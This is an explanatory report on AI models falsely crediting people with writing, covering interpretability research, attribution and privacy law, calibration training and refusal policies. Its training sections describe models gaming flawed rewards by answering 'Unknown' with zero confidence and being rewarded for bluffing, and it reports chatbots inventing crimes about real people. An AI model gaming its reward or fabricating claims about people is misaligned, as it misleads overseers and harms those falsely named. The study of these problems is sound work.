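Anthropic researchers have traced one way that a model comes to give false credit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and worked out which ones strengthen or weaken others. Their account of how the model decides whether to answer a question about a person has four steps:

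1. When a user asks the assistant a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. These features push the model towards saying that it doesn't know.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered basketball.
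4. Sometimes the model recognises a name but lacks the specific fact. The name may still suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model then gives whatever answer seems most plausible.

The last step seems to explain the model's answer when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The guess was sensible because Karpathy works on the same kind of neural network. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

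The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. Weakening the "known answer" features in the Karpathy case eventually made the model decline, and strengthening them in the Batson case made it invent an answer. So whether the model answered depended partly on whether it recognised the person, and it can recognise someone without knowing what they wrote.

This could help explain why invented references favour prominent scholars, since their names are the most likely to suppress the default. Another, simpler explanation is that their names appear more often in training data, so a model that is guessing will produce them more often.

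This evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified copy of the model, then checked their conclusions on the original. They say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish examples where it succeeded. They also had to change some features much more strongly than the model does by itself, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

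The researchers also didn't trace a case in which the model invented a paper. The ImageNet paper exists, so the Karpathy answer was a misattribution. The same mechanism could plausibly lead to a made-up title, because once the model has started to answer, it still has to supply one. It is less clear whether the mechanism applies when someone pastes in a text and asks who wrote it, because the question then contains no name to recognise. A familiar subject or style might have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test this. Larger and newer models may also work differently, particularly if their developers have trained them to decline more often.

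### The right not to be named as an author

Some countries let people object to a false credit without proving damage to their reputation. Others allow narrower legal claims that depend on publicity or commercial use. The table shows how these laws would probably apply if an assistant falsely credited someone in a private answer to one user.

| Law | Who can claim | Invented text | Existing text with the wrong name |
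|---|---|---|---|
| UK false attribution | The person named | Unlikely, because the answer isn't public | Unlikely |
| Australian false attribution | The real author | No, because there is no human author | Unlikely |
| US trademark law | Someone with a commercial interest in their name | Only if users think the person made or approved the product | Rarely |
| US false light | The person named | Unlikely without wide publicity | Unlikely without wide publicity |
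| US right of publicity | The person named | Only if the company uses the name commercially | Rarely |

Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The leading case is *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998). Alan Clark, a Conservative politician, was famous for his indiscreet diaries, and the *Evening Standard* ran a weekly parody of them under titles such as "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". His photograph appeared above the column, and the introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might write.

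Clark did not have to show that he had lost money or standing. Mr Justice Lightman decided that the column as a whole would lead a reasonable reader to think Clark had written it, and that Bradshaw's name was not prominent enough to correct that impression. By the same reasoning, a general notice that an assistant can make mistakes would probably not correct a specific statement that a named person wrote something.

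An AI company would have better defences than the newspaper did. First, there has to be a work. A reference to an imaginary paper has a title, some names and a date, but no text. An invented essay would count as a work, and an invented quotation might if it is long or distinctive enough. English courts have refused to treat a single word as a literary work, but in 2009 the EU's highest court accepted that an 11-word extract could be protected.

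Second, the false credit has to reach the public. The section covers issuing copies under the false name and communicating a work to the public as that person's. A private answer to one user probably does neither. An AI summary shown to everyone who searches for a person is closer to a newspaper column. For communication online, the claimant must also show that the company knew the credit was false or had reason to believe it was, which is much easier to show after a complaint.

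A user who publishes the answer is in a weaker legal position than the company. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), decided under an earlier version of the law, a newspaper turned an interview with the singer Dorothy Squires into a first-person article in words that weren't hers. The jury awarded her £4,300 for libel but only £100 for false attribution. Invented quotations in an English newspaper could lead to a similar claim, though few people would sue over the false credit alone for such a small award.

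Section 84 can also apply to an existing text. If someone reposts an anonymous essay under the name a chatbot suggested, the person named could have a claim against whoever reposted it. The company behind the chatbot faces less legal risk, because the user supplied the essay and the chatbot only gave an opinion about it.

In Australia, by contrast, the Copyright Act 1968 gives the right against false attribution to the real author of the work. In *Meskenas v ACP Publishing* (2006), an artist won after a magazine credited his portrait to another painter. A scholar credited with AI-generated text would therefore have to use another law, such as the ban on misleading conduct in business. Someone who wrote an anonymous essay could object if a website published it under another person's name, but would usually have to admit to having written it, which they may have wanted to avoid.

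### Narrower claims in the United States

The United States has no general right against false attribution of written work. One substitute is the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which bans commercial uses of a name that are likely to mislead people about where a product comes from or who approved it. The novelist Stephen King used it in 1992 to stop a film company from calling its film *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, although the appeals court let the company credit the film as based on his story.

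The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of claim in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had copied and edited an old television series whose copyright had expired, then sold it as its own work. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the ideas or words in them, so a mistake about authorship is not enough by itself to support a claim. Someone like King can still argue that buyers would think he had approved the product, but a chatbot that credits a scholar with an extra paper doesn't usually suggest that the scholar works with the AI company.

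In a July 2025 ruling on AI voice cloning, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) rejected most of the federal trademark and copyright claims against Lovo, a company accused of selling imitations of real people's voices. It let claims proceed under New York's Civil Rights Law, which restricts the commercial use of a person's identity, and under consumer protection and contract law.

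Another possible claim is false light, a form of invasion of privacy. The claimant must show that the defendant gave wide publicity to something false about them, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that the defendant acted with actual malice. The falsehood doesn't have to damage the claimant's reputation. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter described the face and mood of a widow he hadn't seen on his visit, and the Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for her family.

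False light can cover both invented words and a wrong guess about a real text. A prominent atheist might find it highly offensive if a newspaper said he wrote an anonymous sermon, even though most people would think no less of him. But a private chatbot answer lacks the publicity the claim requires, and a dull invented quotation may not be offensive enough. Several states, including New York, Texas and Florida, don't accept false light claims.

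### Grammarly's borrowed experts

The right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names, is now at issue in a dispute over invented writing advice. Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025. According to the journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), subscribers paying $12 a month could upload a draft and would see the message "finding experts to review your piece". Comments then appeared beside their text under the names of real people, including Angwin and Stephen King.

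A typical comment under Angwin's name was "Lead with personal stake". If the user clicked on it, Grammarly gave a longer suggestion and described it as inspired by her. Angwin had never agreed to take part. She found out from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, whose name Grammarly had also used.

Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the names ranged from the psychologist Steven Pinker to obscure academics. The advice could also be bad. The Authors Guild describes a suggestion under Angwin's name to add an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin called this "a deception that could end my career as a journalist". A reader who believed she gave such advice could reasonably doubt her reporting.

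Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, on behalf of herself and hundreds of others. New York law forbids using a living person's name "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent, and California has a similar rule. Superhuman has disabled the feature, and its chief executive calls the claims "without merit", according to the news aggregator AllMind. In June 2026, Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed only coverage of the March filing and no ruling.

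Angwin's claim looks fairly strong because the names were part of what Grammarly was selling. Superhuman's best argument may be that "inspired by" means only that the program drew on her published work. Angwin herself alleges that Grammarly analysed her writing to work out what she would advise, but she also argues that customers would think the experts had given the advice or were at least associated with it. The court will have to weigh the small explanatory words against the prominent name, much as Lightman did with Clark's diary.

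By contrast, a company hasn't used Angwin's name to attract subscribers if its chatbot, in an ordinary answer, tells one user that she wrote an imaginary article or wrongly names her as the author of a real one. A company that advertised a service for matching drafts to famous writers would take a bigger risk, because the names would help sell the service.

### Can data protection law correct the answer?

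In the European Union, the person named may have a simpler claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to demand a correction, known as the right to rectification. A statement that someone wrote a particular paper is personal data about them, so these rules apply even if the statement is neither insulting nor public.

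The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other answers about the person.

In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, alongside correct details about his family and home town. After OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, it stopped giving that answer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. Neither complaint was about authorship, but both rely on duties that would also apply if a model credited someone with words they never wrote.

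A scholar credited with a nonexistent paper would have good evidence of the error, because nobody can produce the paper. Someone wrongly named as the writer of an anonymous post would find the error harder to prove, because a denial alone proves little, just as in a defamation case.

A guess with a percentage, such as "There is a 30% chance that X wrote this", could be a fair estimate even if X didn't write the text. The UK regulator, which applies a very similar law, says organisations should label such inferences as statistically informed guesses and not record them as facts. This would give assistants a legal reason to state their uncertainty, but a label wouldn't excuse a figure that is much too high.

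Even a company that accepts the complaint may not know what to correct. An employee can change a person's entry in a database, but no single weight in a language model contains the sentence "X wrote this paper". The model may have learned only true facts about X's name and field and combined them into a false claim, and it could invent a different paper the next time.

Regulators disagree about how the law applies to the model itself. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to what it produces and not to its weights. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case whether one is. If Hamburg is right, a company could comply by fixing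 the output. If a model does contain personal data, a regulator could in principle order the company to retrain or even delete it.

In practice, companies mostly control the output. They can block an answer, as Microsoft did for Martin Bernklau, or have the assistant search the web before it answers. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it and hides the person's real work along with the false claims. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it had to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had earlier invented a sexual harassment accusation.

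An assistant can discover that a paper doesn't exist by searching for the paper itself, but the search may also find other publications that cite it. A GDPR request to an AI company doesn't remove those citations. The reference to a nonexistent study credited to Luxton-Reilly was still in the publisher's PDF when Denny and colleagues reproduced the reference, and Luxton-Reilly would have to ask the publisher to remove it.

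## How can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence or to decline?

A developer can train a model to state calibrated confidence by scoring its stated confidence as well as its answer, and to decline by penalizing a wrong answer more than no answer. Calibration training has worked well on quiz questions and mathematics, but less well on kinds of question the model wasn't trained on. None of the training studies described here used authorship questions, so the designs below for those questions are proposals.

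### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for the right author and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Naming an author with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, and declining earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) prove that declining is never the best choice on any test scored this way. They compare language models to students who bluff in exams.

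Most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained invented facts. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

Training can build in the same habit. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well, so all-or-nothing scoring reinforces lucky guesses. Developers also use reward models, which are programs that score answers in place of human raters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises evidence that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct.

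Language models can credit a person with work that person did not write. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, and every title and year was wrong.

### Making a wrong name cost more than silence

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a model against a confidence threshold, $t$. A right answer gets 1 point, declining gets 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, naming that person pays on average only when

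$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$. Both sides contain $-pt$, which cancels and leaves $p>t$. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

At $t=0.5$ a wrong name costs 1 point, and at $t=0.9$ it costs 9:

| Chance that the name is right | Average score at t = 0.5 | Average score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −6.0 |
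| 60% | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that the penalty for a mistake is explicit. An instruction to give a best answer even when unsure, like the one Desai and colleagues used, sets the threshold at zero.

The table below applies the rule to their results for current models. It gives each model's score per 1,000 public texts, assuming the model names someone only when its stated confidence is at least 25%.

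| Model | Texts answered | Right when it answers | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% | +184 | −80 |
| Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% | +95 | −249 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29% | 53% | +17 | −1,063 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 52% | +13 | −1,003 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 53% | +8 | −600 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% | −614 | −5,950 |

If Fable 5.2 named someone every time, its score at $t=0.5$ would be −460. Declining three quarters of the time makes the score positive, and the model still gives 80% of its right answers. At $t=0.9$, a program that always declined would outscore all six models. The models would need a higher cutoff, and the right cutoff differs between them. The rule works properly only if a model's confidence is accurate.

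### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises inaccurate confidence. If a model states confidence $q$, its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when the answer is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model's stated confidence $q$ affects only $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q=p$. The $p(1-p)$ term stays the same whatever the model states. For a name with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model says 30%, 0.30 if it says 0% and 0.57 if it says 90%.

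Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, $1-q$ for a right answer and $q$ for a wrong one, the model would do best to state 0% confidence in the same name. The same would hold for any name with less than a 50% chance of being right, and for any name with a higher chance the model would do best to state 100%.

A model can avoid any penalty under the Brier score, though, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

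### Calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for being right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, answers, considers how sure it is and states a confidence. Its reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Using the Brier result above, the average reward is

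$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Honest confidence makes the second term zero and leaves $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one writer has a 60% chance of being the author and another has 20%, naming the first with honest confidence scores 0.36 on average, and naming the second scores 0.04. Giving a deliberately wrong name with 0% confidence scores 0.

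Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness. For both, they measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

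| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

On questions like those in training, the average gap fell from 37 percentage points to 3, and accuracy hardly changed. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

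A well-calibrated model's confidence scores may not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On the first set of questions, the RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In mathematics the figure was 67%, and a second model trained to judge the answers reached 78%.

The reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

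They also checked whether confidence in conflicting answers added up to more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on the training task but often higher on other tests. This check could be useful for authorship because it works even when nobody knows who wrote the text. If a model says 70% for Yglesias in one run and 60% for Alexander in the next, at least one of those figures is too high.

### How a bad reward teaches deliberate mistakes

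Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that RLCR's reward is closely related to the rule for declining. Suppose a model states confidence $q$, and a grader then picks a threshold at random and treats the model as having answered only if $q$ is above it. If the grader picks low thresholds more often, with probability density $2(1-t)$, the average scores for right and wrong answers are

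$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A developer can therefore train a model once to give honest confidence and choose the threshold later.

Small changes to the reward can bring the loophole back. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average reward for an honest answer becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, which is then better. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards and saw this happen. On the hardest questions in a set like Damani's, accuracy was 21% when they rewarded only correctness, 20% with RLCR's reward, 10% with the doubled penalty and 2% with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Sometimes the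 model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

"Unknown" would often be a good answer to an authorship question, but a flawed reward would score the name of a real person just as highly, even if the model could rule that person out. An assistant trained on that reward would accuse someone for no reason if it hid its confidence figure.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit a task where false accusations do so much harm. Most of the models became more cautious as intended, but the reward that most encouraged caution cut the Qwen model's accuracy on the easier questions in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%. None of the new rewards was clearly better than RLCR's.

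### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

Another approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that this encourages calibration, because a model predicts the examples best when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens an answer with even a slight advantage until the model is almost certain of it.

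Xie and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probabilities of the options. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks in three ways. GRPO is the type of reinforcement learning Damani and colleagues also used, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

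| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78% | 0.163 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 88% |
| GRPO | 81% | 0.135 | 81% |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 79% |

According to the paper's summary, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell slightly with both. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can repair confidence than that reinforcement learning damages it.

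Fine-tuning made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do so whenever its confidence was below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a cutoff of 0.7, it looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy that looking up everything would have added. An assistant could use the same method to decide when to search for the original of a text before naming an author.

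Other studies partly support this finding. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO was on average 3% more accurate than fine-tuning but left most confidence scores near 1. However, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also made confidence scores too high when they were based on word probabilities. Xie and colleagues may have avoided this problem by including training examples in which the model judged its own answers.

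The calibration errors of 0.034 here and 0.03 for RLCR don't show which method is better, because the models, the questions and the kinds of confidence all differ.

### A proposed training set for authorship

Desai and colleagues tested existing models and trained none. Forensic linguists do calibrate statistical systems on texts by known authors, but those systems compare two sets of writing and don't answer open questions. An AI company may have trained an assistant to state confidence about authorship without publishing the work. A training set for this could contain at least four kinds of example:

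| Example | Best response |
|---|---|
| A signed text by a writer whose work the model knows | The right name, with honest confidence |
| A text by a volunteer who has published nothing | No name |
| Either of these, with a wrong suspect suggested by the user | The same answer as without the suggestion |
| A list of candidates that leaves out the real author | None of the candidates |

The signed texts should be newer than the model's training data, or the model may have memorized them. Developers should also keep all texts by some authors out of training and use them for testing. To teach the model to lower its confidence when it has less evidence, they could cut the same text to 2,000, 500 and 100 words, or remove citations of the author's own work. Damani and colleagues similarly removed paragraphs.

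Training on texts by unpublished volunteers teaches the model that many authors are unknown to it. The share of these texts in the training set matters because the model will learn it as a base rate. If only a tenth of the training texts are by unknown people but nine tenths of the texts in real use are, the model's confidence will be much too high. Developers also have to decide how the model should decline. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or guess with confidence near zero. For authorship, saying so is clearly better, since a guess with 1% confidence still shows the user a real person's name.

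When the user suggests the wrong author in a training example, the suspect should be plausible, such as a colleague or friend of the real author who writes about the same subjects. The user's suggestion should be right no more often than chance would predict. If it were right in half the examples, the model would learn to treat any accusation as about 50% likely to be true before reading the text. A real user may have good reasons for suspecting someone, but the assistant can't check them and shouldn't include them in its estimate of what the writing shows.

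Developers could also score answers at several levels of detail. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a text is by a British sociologist, 50% that the author is one of three named people, and 30% that it is the first of them. If the second person wrote it, the Brier penalties are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09. Confidence should never increase as the answer gets more specific. With a threshold of 75%, the assistant would give only the broadest answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar aim, behavioural calibration, in which a model gives the most useful answer it is confident enough about.

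A wrong name should get no partial credit for being close. If training rewarded a model for naming someone in the right department, it would encourage the model to accuse the real author's colleagues.

Rewarding correct names would also make the model better at unmasking people, which is the largest problem with this training set. RLCR would do this directly, because part of its reward is for accuracy. One way to avoid this is to leave the model's answers unchanged and train only its confidence. The Brier score is then the only reward needed, because the model can't swap its answer for a worse one. The second model in Damani and colleagues' experiment worked this way, and its calibration was nearly as good as RLCR's.

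### Could familiarity decide when to answer?

Desai and colleagues' figures show what would happen if a model answered only when it rated its familiarity with the real author at 1.5 or more out of 3:

| Model | Texts answered | Right answers kept | Accuracy compared with answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | about 90% | 2.0 times as high |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 79% | 2.6 times as high |

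An assistant can't apply this filter to an anonymous text, because it can only rate the name it is about to give, and it will nearly always know that name.

Familiarity would be more useful when the user supplies the name. If someone asks whether a colleague called Dana Whitlock wrote a complaint, the assistant could first rate its familiarity with that name in a separate query that leaves out the complaint and the accusation. If the rating is low, the assistant has nothing to compare the complaint with, so it should decline or explain that it would need samples of Whitlock's writing. None of the studies described here tested this proposal.

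A high rating should only let the assistant move on to other checks, such as whether it gives the same answer in repeated runs. It should never raise the assistant's confidence, because a model can recognise a person's name without knowing what that person wrote, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy. Common names are also ambiguous, so the model may be familiar with a different Dana Whitlock.

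Developers would also have to set the cutoff separately for each level of reasoning effort. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as moderately familiar, its accuracy rose from 70% at low effort to 85% at maximum. The gain was larger for accounts it rated as only slightly familiar, so a cutoff chosen at low effort would reject answers in many cases that the model could get right at higher effort.

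### Why good results in training may not last

A model that learns to state calibrated confidence on quiz questions may not stay calibrated on authorship. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on other tests, even though those tests also had checkable answers. Authorship is probably further from the training task, because the model has to judge how many people whose writing it has never seen might write the same way. Developers can measure part of this problem by training on some kinds of text, such as book reviews and stories, and testing on others, such as emails.

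A model that is well calibrated on average can also be miscalibrated for particular groups. Suppose a model states 60% confidence for every name. If it is right for 80% of texts by native English speakers and 40% of an equal number by non-native speakers, its overall accuracy is 60%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, where it names the wrong person three times as often. Even Xie and colleagues' repaired model had a calibration error of 0.013 on one task and 0.066 on another. Developers should check calibration separately by language, genre, fame and demographic group, and for the people wrongly named as well as the real authors.

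A model may also decline more often in one setting than in another. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 1,258 Reddit comments through two interfaces. It gave no answer to 323 of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but to only 14 through the API. Across all the public and privately contributed texts in the study, the model answered "anonymous" 151 times, usually citing insufficient evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

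A low rate of wrong names in a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in an app that uses different instructions, remembers earlier conversations or can search the web. Developers would have to repeat the tests in each product, using the short and often leading questions that people type.

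## When should an assistant name an author?

An assistant should name an author when the name is already public or the author is long dead. It should decline when a correct answer would expose someone who chose to stay anonymous. Few people object to naming a dead poet, but declining is more controversial, and today's models rarely do it.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. It tells them not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For example, a model may give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, but not her personal number. This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can switch it off.

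The privacy rule could cover guesses about who wrote a text, though it doesn't mention them. Under the rule, whether information is private depends partly on context, so a person's name is private when they leave it off a complaint but not when they sign a column with it. Models may share facts about public figures that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm, but that exception probably wouldn't cover a politician's secret blog.

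OpenAI also lets models translate, summarise or classify private material that a user pastes in, because the user already has it. But the model may not add or infer restricted information that the material doesn't contain. This exception therefore probably doesn't let a model guess who wrote an unsigned text, though someone could argue that naming an author is a kind of classification.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These values can conflict when a manager asks who wrote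 a complaint, because a full answer would name a writer who needs to stay anonymous. The assistant can still be honest by answering "I won't guess" instead of pretending to have no idea.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice. One difference is that OpenAI's explanation of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Under the constitution, much depends on whether Claude understands why identifying who wrote an anonymous complaint is riskier than identifying who wrote a poem. OpenAI's models have a privacy rule, but they must still decide whether it covers authorship.

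According to ConductAtlas' *Speaker Identification Refusal Mitigation*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to decline to identify anyone, including celebrities, from their voice alone. The model could still attribute famous historical quotations to the people who said them.

A similar rule for writing would let an assistant name an author if it can trace the text to a signed source, but not infer a name from style. This rule would be harder to apply than the voice rule, because a model can't reliably tell whether it remembers a passage or is guessing from its style. An assistant with web search could check by finding the signed original.

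### How often do models decline?

In practice, models nearly always answer. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models they tested, but refusals through the API were still below 2% of texts, counting those that Anthropic's own systems blocked. Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of texts and Opus 5.5 for 6.0% if answers of "anonymous" are included. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol refused even less often, so the company's privacy rule evidently does little to stop its models from naming authors, at least through the API.

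The same model can behave very differently from one product to another. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments (26%) in Claude Code, but for only 14 (1%) through the API. The difference probably comes from each product's instructions and safeguards.

Desai and colleagues, who told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, take the Claude Code result as evidence that developers could make their models refuse more often. But they don't report whether the 323 comments were especially sensitive. A tool that declines a quarter of requests at random would turn away many harmless users and still expose most of the people at risk.

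Claude may already treat some kinds of document differently. Piper reports that Opus 4.7 was reluctant to identify the author of her old college application essay, and mentions no such reluctance about her columns or her novel. The reluctance makes sense because college applicants are usually young and unknown to the public, even though Piper was by then a well-known journalist asking about herself.

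### The case for declining

An assistant could decline to name the author of any unsigned text by a living person. The best argument for this policy is that exposure is permanent and the assistant doesn't know who is asking. A worried friend and a violent former partner could paste in the same anonymous post and give the same reason for wanting to know who wrote it. Making the assistant more accurate would not protect the writer from the former partner.

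Piper also argues that anonymity benefits society. She says societies easily make it impossible to voice reasonable opinions or live good lives, and that "anonymity is the only protection for the outcast". Piper, a gay woman, points out that for most of American history people like her could hardly have admitted under their own names how they lived. She would accept anonymous abuse and propaganda to hear important things that people would lose their jobs for saying.

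The policy only works if the assistant applies it consistently. Suppose a manager asks about each of 40 employees. If the assistant answers "probably not" 39 times and declines once, it has identified the writer. The same thing happens if it declines only when it recognises the author. It therefore has to decide whether to answer based on the kind of text and request, before it considers any names. It also has to avoid descriptions that point to the writer, such as "someone in the finance team who joined last year".

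Refusing also has drawbacks, which depend on what counts as "unsigned". Most texts that people paste into an assistant have no byline, including signed articles copied without the name. An assistant that declined all of these couldn't help a reader who wants to credit a living poet or find out who really wrote a line attributed to Einstein. The policy should therefore apply only to texts that were published or sent without a name, so the assistant has to look for a signed original first.

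Even with this exception, some scholars would lose out. The *Times Literary Supplement* printed its reviews without the reviewers' names until the mid-1970s, and some of those reviewers may still be alive. A historian who asks who wrote a 1972 review would get no help, though the reviewer probably has little to fear by now.

The policy would also affect people trying to detect fraud. Suppose a woman receives emails in her brother's name asking for money. She needs to know whether he wrote them, but doesn't need the fraudster's name. The assistant can help by comparing the emails with his earlier ones. A manager could use the same method, called authorship verification, to test whether a suspect wrote an anonymous text. The woman's emails, however, carry her brother's name, so an assistant can check it under the policy without exposing anyone who chose to be anonymous.

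Refusing to name an author does more harm when the anonymous writer is harming someone. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that the technology could identify bots and teenagers who abuse other teenagers online. Another reader replied that a language model can't prove authorship beyond reasonable doubt, but might one day help persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. Investigators who can obtain account records would then make the final identification. But if the police weren't interested, a victim would still have reason to resent the assistant's refusal.

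### The case for naming with evidence

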